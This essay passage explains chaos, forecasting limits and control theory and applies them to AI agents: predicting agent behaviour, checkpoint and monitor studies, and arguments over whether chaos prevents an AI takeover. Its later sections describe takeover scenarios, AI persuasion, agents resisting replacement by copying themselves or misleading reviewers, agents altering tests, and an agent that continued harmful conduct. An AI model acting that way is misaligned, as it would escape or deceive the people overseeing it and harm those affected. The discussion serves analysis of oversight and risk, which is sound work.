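People and agents may also change their behaviour because of a forecast. Suppose a traffic service forecasts that a share f of drivers will take a certain road, and a share g(f) then takes it. If g(f) = 0.6 − 0.5f, a forecast of 60 percent is wrong, because only 30 percent then take the road. A forecast of 40 percent is right, since g(0.4) = 0.4. At least one correct forecast exists whenever g is continuous. But if 80 percent of drivers take the road when the forecast is below 50 percent, and 20 percent take it otherwise, no published forecast can be correct. Agents that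 read the same forecast and follow the same rule could cause such jumps. A forecaster could avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret, but then nobody else could use it.

### Why behaviour in a new environment may be undetermined

An agent can be unpredictable in a new environment even without chaos or randomness. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can infer about an agent's decisions in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. The paper assumes that the agent has an internal model of the world, always takes the action that it expects to give the best average result, and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the familiar environment. The observer has unlimited data from that environment but can't see the agent's internal model.

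Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar environment, 40 percent of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of these patients (40 percent of all patients), and treatment A works for half of them (20 percent of all patients). The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy.

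The data don't show how well the treatments would work for the other 60 percent of patients once their blood pressure is healthy. The AI might believe that either treatment would help anywhere from none to all of them, so its estimate of the overall success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent for B and from 20 to 80 percent for A. Because these ranges overlap, an AI that expects A to do better and one that expects B to do better could have behaved identically so far.

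Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out an action. In this example, let P be the share of patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, and let q be the share of all patients who had healthy blood pressure and for whom a given treatment worked. The agent's estimate for that treatment must lie between q and q + 1 − P. The observer can rule out treatment A only if the lowest possible estimate for B is above the highest possible estimate for A:

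q(B) > q(A) + 1 − P.

If 90 percent of patients had healthy blood pressure from the start, and the treatments worked for the same proportions of them, the estimate for B would be at least 90 percent and the estimate for A at most 55 percent, so the AI would certainly choose B. If the condition fails for every pair of actions, then for any action and any alternative to it, some possible internal model fits the data and favours that action over the alternative.

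Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible internal models and can make more of its decisions predictable. But Bellot and colleagues also proved that if the agent knows some part of its environment has changed but isn't told how, the observer can't rule out any action.

This limit differs from the one chaos imposes. It can affect the agent's first decision in the new environment, before any difference has had time to grow, and measuring the agent's surroundings more exactly would not remove it. More runs in the familiar environment would not help either, because the observer already has unlimited data from there. The theorems cover every internal model that fits the data, including many that training may be unlikely to produce, so real agents could be more predictable than this worst case. A developer can also avoid the limit by testing the agent in the new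 environment or an accurate copy of it.

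## Steering a chaotic system without predicting it

A person balancing a broomstick on one hand can't predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, but they can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand a little whenever it tips. The same approach can work for chaotic systems. A controller only has to know roughly where the system is now and what it will do before the next correction, while a forecaster must know the starting state precisely enough for the whole period. In the doubling map, knowing twenty binary digits of the starting state lets a forecaster predict about twenty steps. A controller who receives new digits at every step and can nudge the state can keep steering indefinitely.

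### Small corrections near an unstable orbit

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, turned this idea into a method. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. These are cycles that the system would repeat forever if it started exactly on one, but that it leaves after the slightest disturbance. A chaotic trajectory also comes close to each of these orbits sooner or later. The method has five steps:

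1. Record the system as it runs freely, and look for moments when it nearly repeats itself. These reveal the unstable orbits. Choose one on which the system performs well.
2. Measure how fast the system leaves that orbit, and how the orbit moves when an adjustable setting, such as a voltage, changes slightly.
3. Leave the setting alone until the system happens to come close to the orbit.
4. Change the setting just enough to put the next state on the orbit, or on a path that leads to it.
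5. Observe the new state and correct again. If a disturbance throws the system far off, return to step 3.

*The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) explains the method with the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x). At r = 3.8, x wanders irregularly between about 0.18 and 0.95. The simplest unstable orbit is the single point x* = 1 − 1/r ≈ 0.7368, which the map sends to itself. Near this point, each step multiplies the deviation x − x* by about −1.8, so x alternates between the two sides of x* and moves further away.

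Suppose the controller can change r by a small amount Δr at each step. The next deviation is then approximately

−1.8(x − x*) + 0.194 Δr,

where 0.194 is x*(1 − x*). Setting this to zero gives the correction, Δr = 9.28(x − x*).

If x is 0.74, the deviation is 0.0032 and the correction raises r by 0.0293, to 3.8293. The next x is then 0.7368, less than 0.0001 from the target, and the next correction is about −0.0008. Without corrections, x would be at 0.83 after six steps and at 0.53 after seven.

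A controller limited to small corrections must wait longer before it can act. If r may change by at most 0.03, the controller can act only when x is within about 0.0032 of the target. x would come that close about once in 120 steps if it visited all parts of its range equally often. Halving the largest allowed correction doubles the average wait.

The sensitivity to small changes that ruins the forecast also lets a tiny push steer the system. The same map has another unstable orbit, which alternates between 0.3737 and 0.8894. A controller can stop holding x on one orbit, wait until it comes near the other, and hold it there. Ott and colleagues point out that a system already following a stable cycle offers no such choice, because small adjustments would change its cycle only slightly.

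Random noise doesn't disrupt control if it is always small enough for the next correction to cancel. An occasional larger disturbance pushes the system off the orbit, and control can't resume until the system wanders back near it. In simulations by Ott and colleagues, the state stayed near the target orbit for long periods, interrupted by bursts of chaotic motion that became rarer as the noise got weaker.

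The Caltech lecture notes *Controlling Chaos* explain that chaos only ensures that the system eventually comes near the orbit. Once it is near, standard methods for controlling linear systems work. Ott's *Controlling Chaos* (2006) reports that experimenters have used the method on mechanical systems, lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions. It also describes how NASA sent an old space probe with little remaining fuel to a comet in 1985, which was possible because the probe's motion under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon was chaotic.

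### How much a controller has to observe

The data-rate theorem of control theory gives the minimum amount of information that a controller needs. It applies to linear systems, in which each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues μ are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state in particular directions, and a deviation grows in any direction where the size of μ is above 1. To keep the state bounded, the controller must receive at least

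R = Σ log₂|μᵢ|

bits per step, where the sum runs over the unstable eigenvalues. A system with eigenvalues of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 needs at least 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step. The third direction needs none, because deviations in it shrink on their own.

Suppose a single deviation doubles at each step, and the controller knows it to within an interval of width w. One step later the interval is 2w wide. One bit of information is enough to identify which half contains the deviation, which brings the width back to w. One bit per step therefore keeps the width constant only if nothing else adds uncertainty. If unknown disturbances widen the interval by another 0.1 at each step, the new width with one bit is (2w + 0.1)/2 = w + 0.05, so the uncertainty grows forever. With two bits, it is (2w + 0.1)/4, and the width settles at 0.05. In principle, any average rate above one bit per step is enough to keep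 the uncertainty bounded.

A controller can succeed with crude information. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, consider a state that grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and then receives an unknown push of up to 0.5 in either direction. The theorem requires 0.58 bits per step. The controller gets one bit, which tells it only whether the state is positive. It subtracts 1.5 if so and adds 1.5 if not. After the growth and the push, a state that was between 0 and 2 is between −0.5 and 3.5, and subtracting 1.5 brings it to between −2 and 2. The same holds for negative states, so a state that starts in this range never leaves it.

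A controller can still fail at a high average rate if the observations arrive irregularly. In another example by Sahai and Mitter, each observation reveals the state exactly, but half of them are lost at random. The deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 with each lost observation, so a run of k losses multiplies its square by 2.25^k. Such a run has a probability of 1/2^k. The product, 1.125^k, grows with k, so rare long gaps make the average squared deviation grow without limit. The average size of the deviation stays bounded, because 1.5/2 is below 1, so whether the controller is good enough depends on how steeply the harm rises with the size of the deviation.

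The information must also concern the part of the system that is unstable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* that the same minimum applies to the information the sensors pick up, even if the sensors are noisy and nonlinear. No later processing can make up for what the sensors miss. An agent's log may likewise run to thousands of words and still leave out whether a backup succeeded.

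For nonlinear systems, the information needed depends on the controller's goal. Near a fixed point, the same sum applies to the linear approximation of the system, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). Holding the logistic map at 0.7368 therefore takes at least log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85, bits per step. Keeping x between 0.18 and 0.95 takes none, because the map does that by itself. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, proved a general lower bound for keeping a state within certain chaotic sets. This bound is the total instability minus the part that does not push the state out of the set. An overseer who only needs an agent to stay within acceptable limits may likewise need far less information than one who wants it to follow an exact sequence of actions.

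The horizon formula, T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), also gives the longest safe interval between checks. Here λ is the rate at which deviations grow, δ is the error left after a check, and Δ is the largest deviation the controller can still correct. If deviations double at each step, δ is 0.001 and Δ is 0.1, then T is 6.6 steps, so the controller has to check at least every six steps. Training that lowers λ, for example with the penalty Young and Pugeault added, lengthens this interval.

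### Checkpoints in long agent runs

Nobody has measured an eigenvalue for a language-model agent at work, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how often to check one. But with software, unlike a laser or a spacecraft, we can correct errors by saving the state and returning to it later.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Their program saved the agent's text and working files before every decision. An agent that was stuck could choose an earlier checkpoint, write a note about what had gone wrong, and continue from there. After each submission, an automatic check told the agent the first requirement it had not met. The table shows the success rates of GPT-5.4 with and without parts of the system:

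| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Restore files and text, keep notes | 87.8% |
| Restore text only, keep notes | 43.9% |
| Restore files only, keep notes | 65.9% |
| Restore files and text, keep no notes | 51.2% |

Restoring the text without the files was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent then worked from a record that no longer matched its files. Rewinding helped modestly on tasks that normally took few steps and much more on longer ones.

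In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and then list a set of image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. An agent that could not return to an earlier state repaired the library, then ran the listing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files, and it never recovered the originals. A second agent restarted from the beginning after each failure, which restored the files but erased its repairs, and it failed 26 times in a row. A third agent, which had checkpoints, made the same mistake, returned to the moment just before it, and finished the task.

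In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain the rule behind this choice, which is to restore the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent. Any later checkpoint would leave the problem in place, while an earlier one would throw away good work. Their system also separates lessons that remain true after a rollback, such as "the door needs a key", from claims about the present that may not, such as "I have the key".

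They also varied how often a reviewer, played by the same language model, checked the run. After each check that found no need to roll back, the reviewer rated the urgency ρ of the next check from 0 to 1, and the program waited 4 + 4(1 − ρ) steps before it. The agent could also ask for a review. With both kinds of review, an agent using DeepSeek-V3 solved 76.75 percent of tasks in simulated science experiments, with an average of 7.1 reviews per task. When a fixed interval replaced the flexible one, reviews rose to 7.8 per task, but the success rate fell to 69.00 percent.

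This result doesn't establish that flexible intervals are better in general. When the agent could not ask for reviews, the fixed schedule scored slightly higher (74.54 percent) than the flexible one (72.32 percent). Gaps of this size can also arise by chance, since Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of up to 6 points between runs of an unchanged coding agent.

### When correction fails

A correction based on an old observation can increase the deviation. Suppose a deviation x doubles at each step, and the controller subtracts twice the deviation it observes. With a current observation, this removes the deviation at once. If the observation is one step old, the rule becomes

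x(t+1) = 2x(t) − 2x(t−1).

Starting from 1 and 2, the deviation goes 2, 0, −4, −8, −8, 0, 16, in growing swings. Making the correction weaker or stronger does not help. The controller can fix this by calculating the present deviation from the old observation and its own last correction. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) do something similar for chaotic systems that move too fast for the original method. They work out each correction one or more cycles ahead. Control therefore still needs a forecast, but only for the length of the delay.

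A corrector that reacts to the agent also becomes part of the closed loop. Zhuang and colleagues tested a monitor that reviewed every action and rejected those it judged unsafe. With GPT-5.4, the agent completed markedly fewer tasks than it did without the monitor, and all three runs had the same outcome on only 48.8 percent of tasks. Agents that restarted after failures reached 90.2 percent. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the low figure to the monitor's interruptions, but part of the gap may arise simply because runs disagree most often when the chance of success is close to one half.

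Unnecessary rollbacks can do harm too. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 solved 67.9 percent of science tasks with no recovery system, but 53.5 percent with an earlier method that rolled back about three times per task. The new method averaged less than one rollback per task.

In committees of models, the chair may have played a similar role, since its instructions to build consensus made the decision less predictable. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) suggest using ideas from the control of chaos to find small interventions that stabilize a committee, and they cite the effect of shorter memory as early evidence. They have not tried a method like that of Ott and colleagues, which would require knowing how a committee responds to a small change.

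Even a perfect observation is useless if it comes when the deviation is already too large to correct. Suppose again that a deviation doubles at each step, and that the controller can then reduce it by at most 1. A deviation of 0.9 becomes 0.8, then 0.6, 0.2 and 0. A deviation of 1.1 becomes 1.2, then 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6, and keeps growing whatever the controller does. A deviation of 0.6 can easily be corrected at once, but after one step's delay it is 1.2, which is too large. Stopping the system can give the controller more time if the deviation also stops growing, as the five-second trading pause did in 2010.

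Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. The checkpoints of Zhuang and colleagues restore files, but they can't recall an email or reverse a payment. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) therefore proposes placing checks according to an action's effects, not at fixed intervals. An agent may try anything in an isolated copy of the software, but a check must come before it does something irreversible or before others start building on its result. If a second team has already used a faulty result, restoring the first agent's files no longer removes the error.

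Mandl and colleagues also want the criteria fixed in advance and out of the agent's reach, so that it can't change the tests to fit its work. They propose a design but report no experiment, and they acknowledge that a check covers only what its criteria mention. In their example, an agent adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment system. If the tests don't specify whether lowercase letters are allowed, one run may accept them and another reject them, and both versions pass.

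## What the limit implies for catastrophic risk

An AI that tried to take control from people would have to anticipate how they, their institutions and the physical world would react. If those systems are chaotic, no amount of intelligence would let it forecast them in detail for long. People who want to know whether an AI is dangerous likewise can't forecast in detail what it will do.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

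*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates the limit for a simplified pinball table. Three disks, each with radius R = 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. There is no friction, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Let b be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of a disk. The ball then hits the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small error db changes this angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrives, so its new direction is off by 2dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error is at least 2L dθ, which is at least

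(2L/R) db = 5 db.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the size of an atom, 10^-10 metres, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. A ball that should hit the centre of a disk could then miss the disk entirely. A player who can place the ball only to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it at the fourth bounce, so a millionfold gain in precision extends the prediction by only eight bounces.

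Heninger attributes the atomic limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. But for a steel ball of about 80 grams, that principle would allow an error as small as about 10^-17 metres, enough to predict about 22 bounces. Heat and rough surfaces would make the forecast fail sooner. The argument does not depend on the exact number, because more precision adds so few bounces.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, generalises the point to other chaotic systems. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. In the group's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger and Aysja Johnson apply the limit to a story about a superintelligence confined to a box. The AI says something that slightly changes its operator's tone in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events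 that no human could follow, ending with tiny factories that can kill everyone.

The argument against this plan has three premises:

- The plan works only if the AI correctly predicts every link in the chain.
- At least one link passes through a chaotic system, such as the weather or a human brain.
- Noise at the scale of atoms, which nobody can remove, grows in that system until it changes what happens next.

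If all three premises hold, the plan fails no matter how intelligent the AI is. Heninger and Johnson know the story only from conversations, and they acknowledge that few people's concerns about AI depend on it. Whether the argument also rules out more realistic plans depends mostly on the first premise.

### Plans that don't need a long forecast

Most successful long plans don't require detailed forecasts, contrary to the first premise. The final campaign to eradicate smallpox took more than ten years, and nobody could have predicted where each outbreak would occur. Health workers instead looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one.

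Good pinball players also need only short forecasts. Heninger describes how they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the parts of the table where it moves chaotically. The example shows only that chaos limits prediction. Heninger concludes that it limits a player's abilities too, but a player can keep scoring without ever looking more than one shot ahead. A player who didn't care about the rules could also open the machine and change the score.

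When *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that a capable AI system asked to solve a problem would propose plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". It could avoid chaotic routes, prepare for several outcomes, and correct its course along the way, as controllers of chaotic systems do.

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each attempt at a step has an 80 percent chance of success. An agent that gets one attempt at each step completes the plan about 1 percent of the time. If it can see when a step has failed and try up to two more times, it completes the plan about 85 percent of the time. But people may notice a failed attempt and stop the agent for good. With unlimited attempts, the agent completes the plan 61 percent of the time if people catch one failure in ten, and 9 percent of the time if they catch half. In this example,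 the agent's chances depend much more on oversight than on its ability to forecast.

Heninger and Johnson accept much of this. They note that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or steer it, and that it is hard to prove systems with many variables are chaotic. On a related page about chaos in humans, AI Impacts adds that unpredictable people "might still be controllable", though controlling them would require suitable signals that arrive faster than the chaos amplifies small differences.

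Heninger and Johnson also point out that planners have a reason to make the world less chaotic. Their examples are planned forests and cities, which tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. This makes the limit on prediction less reassuring, since an AI might respond to it by restricting what people can do.

The argument that chaos prevents an AI takeover holds only if every workable route to one passes through chaos that the AI can neither avoid nor correct for. Nobody has shown this. The argument would also be stronger if people had already found most of what is predictable in the world, but nobody has shown that either, and the continued progress of science is evidence against it.

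### Whether intelligence helps less over long periods

Barak and Edelman (2022) make a more moderate claim in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI systems may one day far exceed today's people at many tasks and may have long-term goals, but argue that such systems would face people with powerful AI tools of their own. They doubt, for example, that a company run entirely by AI would have a decisive advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

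Their main reason is that forecasts get worse with time. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple rule, such as using the historical average, over a short period, but its errors grow over longer periods until it does no better than the rule. More intelligence then helps little. They call the real world "chaotic" in this loose sense, without claiming that it meets the mathematical definition.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above it, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to long-term leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent.

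Barak and Edelman also expect long-term planning to be hard to train. If an agent gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step could lead to a dead end, the chance of any reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 2 percent risk per step, 13 percent of attempts get past 100 steps, but only 0.004 percent get past 500. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and they doubt that such training would consistently produce long-term goals.

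Agents have since become much better at long tasks, and METR now estimates that some can do work that would take a skilled human 27 hours. This weakens the argument about training, but it does not show that AI can plan over years. Barak and Edelman would still call most of these tasks short-term, because someone can judge the result as soon as the work is done.

Heninger and Johnson agree that extra intelligence helps less when a system is chaotic, but they have several reservations. The length of a plan matters less than how chaotic the system is. Good rules of thumb can be hard to find and use, so the best long-term planning may still take great skill. The Swedish scores could also reflect a trade-off, if companies choose leaders partly for charisma. And people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson therefore think people with limited AI tools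 are unlikely to be able to compete with a superintelligence. They take the argument to show that the gap is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

Even a small gap can matter if decisions are frequent. Someone who chooses correctly 52 percent of the time looks almost the same as someone who tosses a coin, but over 1,000 independent decisions, the first person has about an 89 percent chance of getting more than half right. Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Barak and Edelman's essay, is that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, while the essay has to cast doubt on all of them.

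### Persuasion without simulating a brain

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos may also protect people from manipulation. An AI could try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing many messages on the simulation and sending the most effective one. But small differences in chaotic networks of neurons typically grow by a factor of e in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even an extremely accurate simulation would soon behave differently from the original.

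But brains are not always chaotic. Maxwell Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes electrode recordings from the brains of 20 people over 3 to 12 days. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted what the people were doing, with bursts of chaotic activity when their behaviour changed. A forecaster might therefore predict someone's general behaviour without predicting their exact thoughts. Another comment on *superintelligence is not omniscience* grants that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, but calls such a forecast "a crazy thing to expect anyway".

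Persuasion doesn't require such forecasts either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and human persuaders discuss British policy questions with members of the public. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

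| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 points |
| AI without these limits | About 13 points |

All the models used the same general strategy of providing information. Without limits, they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when they had to write at human speed and length. Across the groups, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent, so the AI's advantage did not depend on telling the truth.

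In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave models details such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. This added only 0.43 points to the models' persuasive effect on average, and never more than 1 point. Chaos may well make it impossible to simulate a person's brain, but an AI can still out-persuade experts by using methods that work on most people.

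Heninger and Johnson also guessed that the ceiling on manipulation is fairly low, and some evidence supports this. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view whenever an economic policy came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

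These limits don't require chaos in the brain, because people may forget an argument, hear other arguments or avoid the conversation. An AI that needs help from only one person can succeed even if its arguments have only a modest effect on average, and it doesn't need to predict who will agree. If each person it asks has an independent 1 percent chance of agreeing to something harmful, the chance that at least one of 300 agrees is 95 percent.

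### Unforeseeable moves and a foreseeable result

People who forecast an AI can also do without the details in some cases. A chess engine is a familiar example. According to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the highest chess rating any human has reached is 2882, while the best engines are above 3600. In the rating system, a player's expected score against an opponent is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

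where d is the player's lead in rating points and a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 718 points gives an expected score of 98 percent. This is a rough estimate, because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines.

An amateur playing against a chess engine can confidently predict that the engine will win but not which moves it will play. If the amateur could predict every move, they could play those moves and be as strong as the engine. Barak and Edelman note that even experts often can't explain a move by AlphaZero when it is played, but understand its purpose by the end of the game.

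If the opponent changes one early move, almost every later position may be different, but the engine still steers the game towards a win because it chooses each move after seeing the opponent's last one. Many positions count as checkmate, so two trajectories can be far apart in every detail that a Lyapunov exponent measures and still have the same outcome.

The result is predictable only because the engine has a known goal and a large advantage. Between two equal engines, a forecaster can't reliably name a winner, and a human master can beat a stronger engine that starts with enough pieces missing. The example shows that uncertainty about an AI's methods is no reason to be equally uncertain about the result. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would defeat people, who can change the rules, withhold resources or switch the system off.

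This also affects how much weight to give a detailed story about a catastrophe. Suppose there are 1,000 mutually exclusive ways an AI could cause one, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The total probability is 10 percent, although each story is very unlikely. But a long list of stories is not enough to establish such a figure, because they may all require the same thing, such as an AI that wants to take control. If that is very unlikely, the total probability is also very low.

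### Accidents and stable goals

The effect of chaos on a risk forecast depends on what causes the harm. An agent might misread a log and delete a hospital's backups in one run, but do the job correctly in another. But an agent that consistently tried to avoid being replaced would pursue that goal in every run, though it might copy itself in one, mislead its reviewers in another and delay its replacement in a third.

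| | Accident | Stable bad goal |
|---|---|---|
| After a small change to the run | The harm may disappear | The agent may reach the same result another way |
| After people block one method | That kind of accident stops | The agent looks for another method |
| With many copies | Failures are spread out if their causes are independent | Many copies may act when the same opportunity arises |

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of an accident per day. The company sees about one accident a day and can learn from it. Now suppose the copies share a bad goal and all act on it at once when a certain opportunity arises, which has the same one in 10,000 chance per day. The long-run average is still one failure a day, but there is a 96 percent chance that the first year passes without any.

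Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent in longer runs, which suggests that accidents may make up a large share of failures. This does not rule out failures that are not accidents, and accidents can be catastrophic too. If an agent works in a system near a tipping point, such as a volatile market, a tiny difference may determine whether a mistake has small or enormous consequences. Forecasters may then be unable to predict even the outcome of a single run.

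One way to tell the two causes apart is to change the run and see whether the harm still occurs. AISI did part of this when it replayed the Mythos 5 incident. The agent continued the harmful conduct after repeated clarifications that the target was real, but it usually stopped when explicitly told not to proceed. We would not expect that from an agent determined to reach its goal regardless of instructions. A more direct test would block the agent's method without forbidding the result, then check whether it found another way.

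### What tests before release can support

No run after release will exactly repeat a test, so a developer can't promise that an agent will take the same steps it took in testing. Most safety claims don't depend on that promise. For example, a developer might claim that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one run in 1,000. Variety among test runs is useful for checking this claim because it shows more of what could happen.

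Rerunning a single failed run is weak evidence that a fix works. Suppose an agent deletes a database, the developer changes its instructions, and the agent doesn't delete it when restarted from the same point. A slightly different error message might still lead to the same deletion. The developer would have to test many variations of the situation to show that the change worked.

Short tests also provide little evidence about long deployments. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean runs of one hour each put the chance of failure below 0.1 percent, but only for the first hour. If the true risk were 0.1 percent in every hour, an agent that ran for 500 hours would have a 39 percent chance of failing. The risk could also rise over time, because the agent's earlier actions change the files, people and other systems around it.

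When an agent has a stable bad goal, the number of test runs matters less than whether the tests include an opportunity the agent would act on. Testers would learn nothing about the goal from a million runs without such an opportunity, or from runs in which the agent behaved well because it recognised the test.

Some safety claims don't depend on predicting the agent. If a payment system reliably blocks any transfer above 1,000 euros that a person hasn't approved, the limit holds whatever the agent does. Barak and Edelman favour more work on this kind of prevention, including software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. They point out that it would also protect against malicious people. But the proof would cover only the software, and an agent that can't get around the payment limit could still try to persuade someone to approve the transfer.
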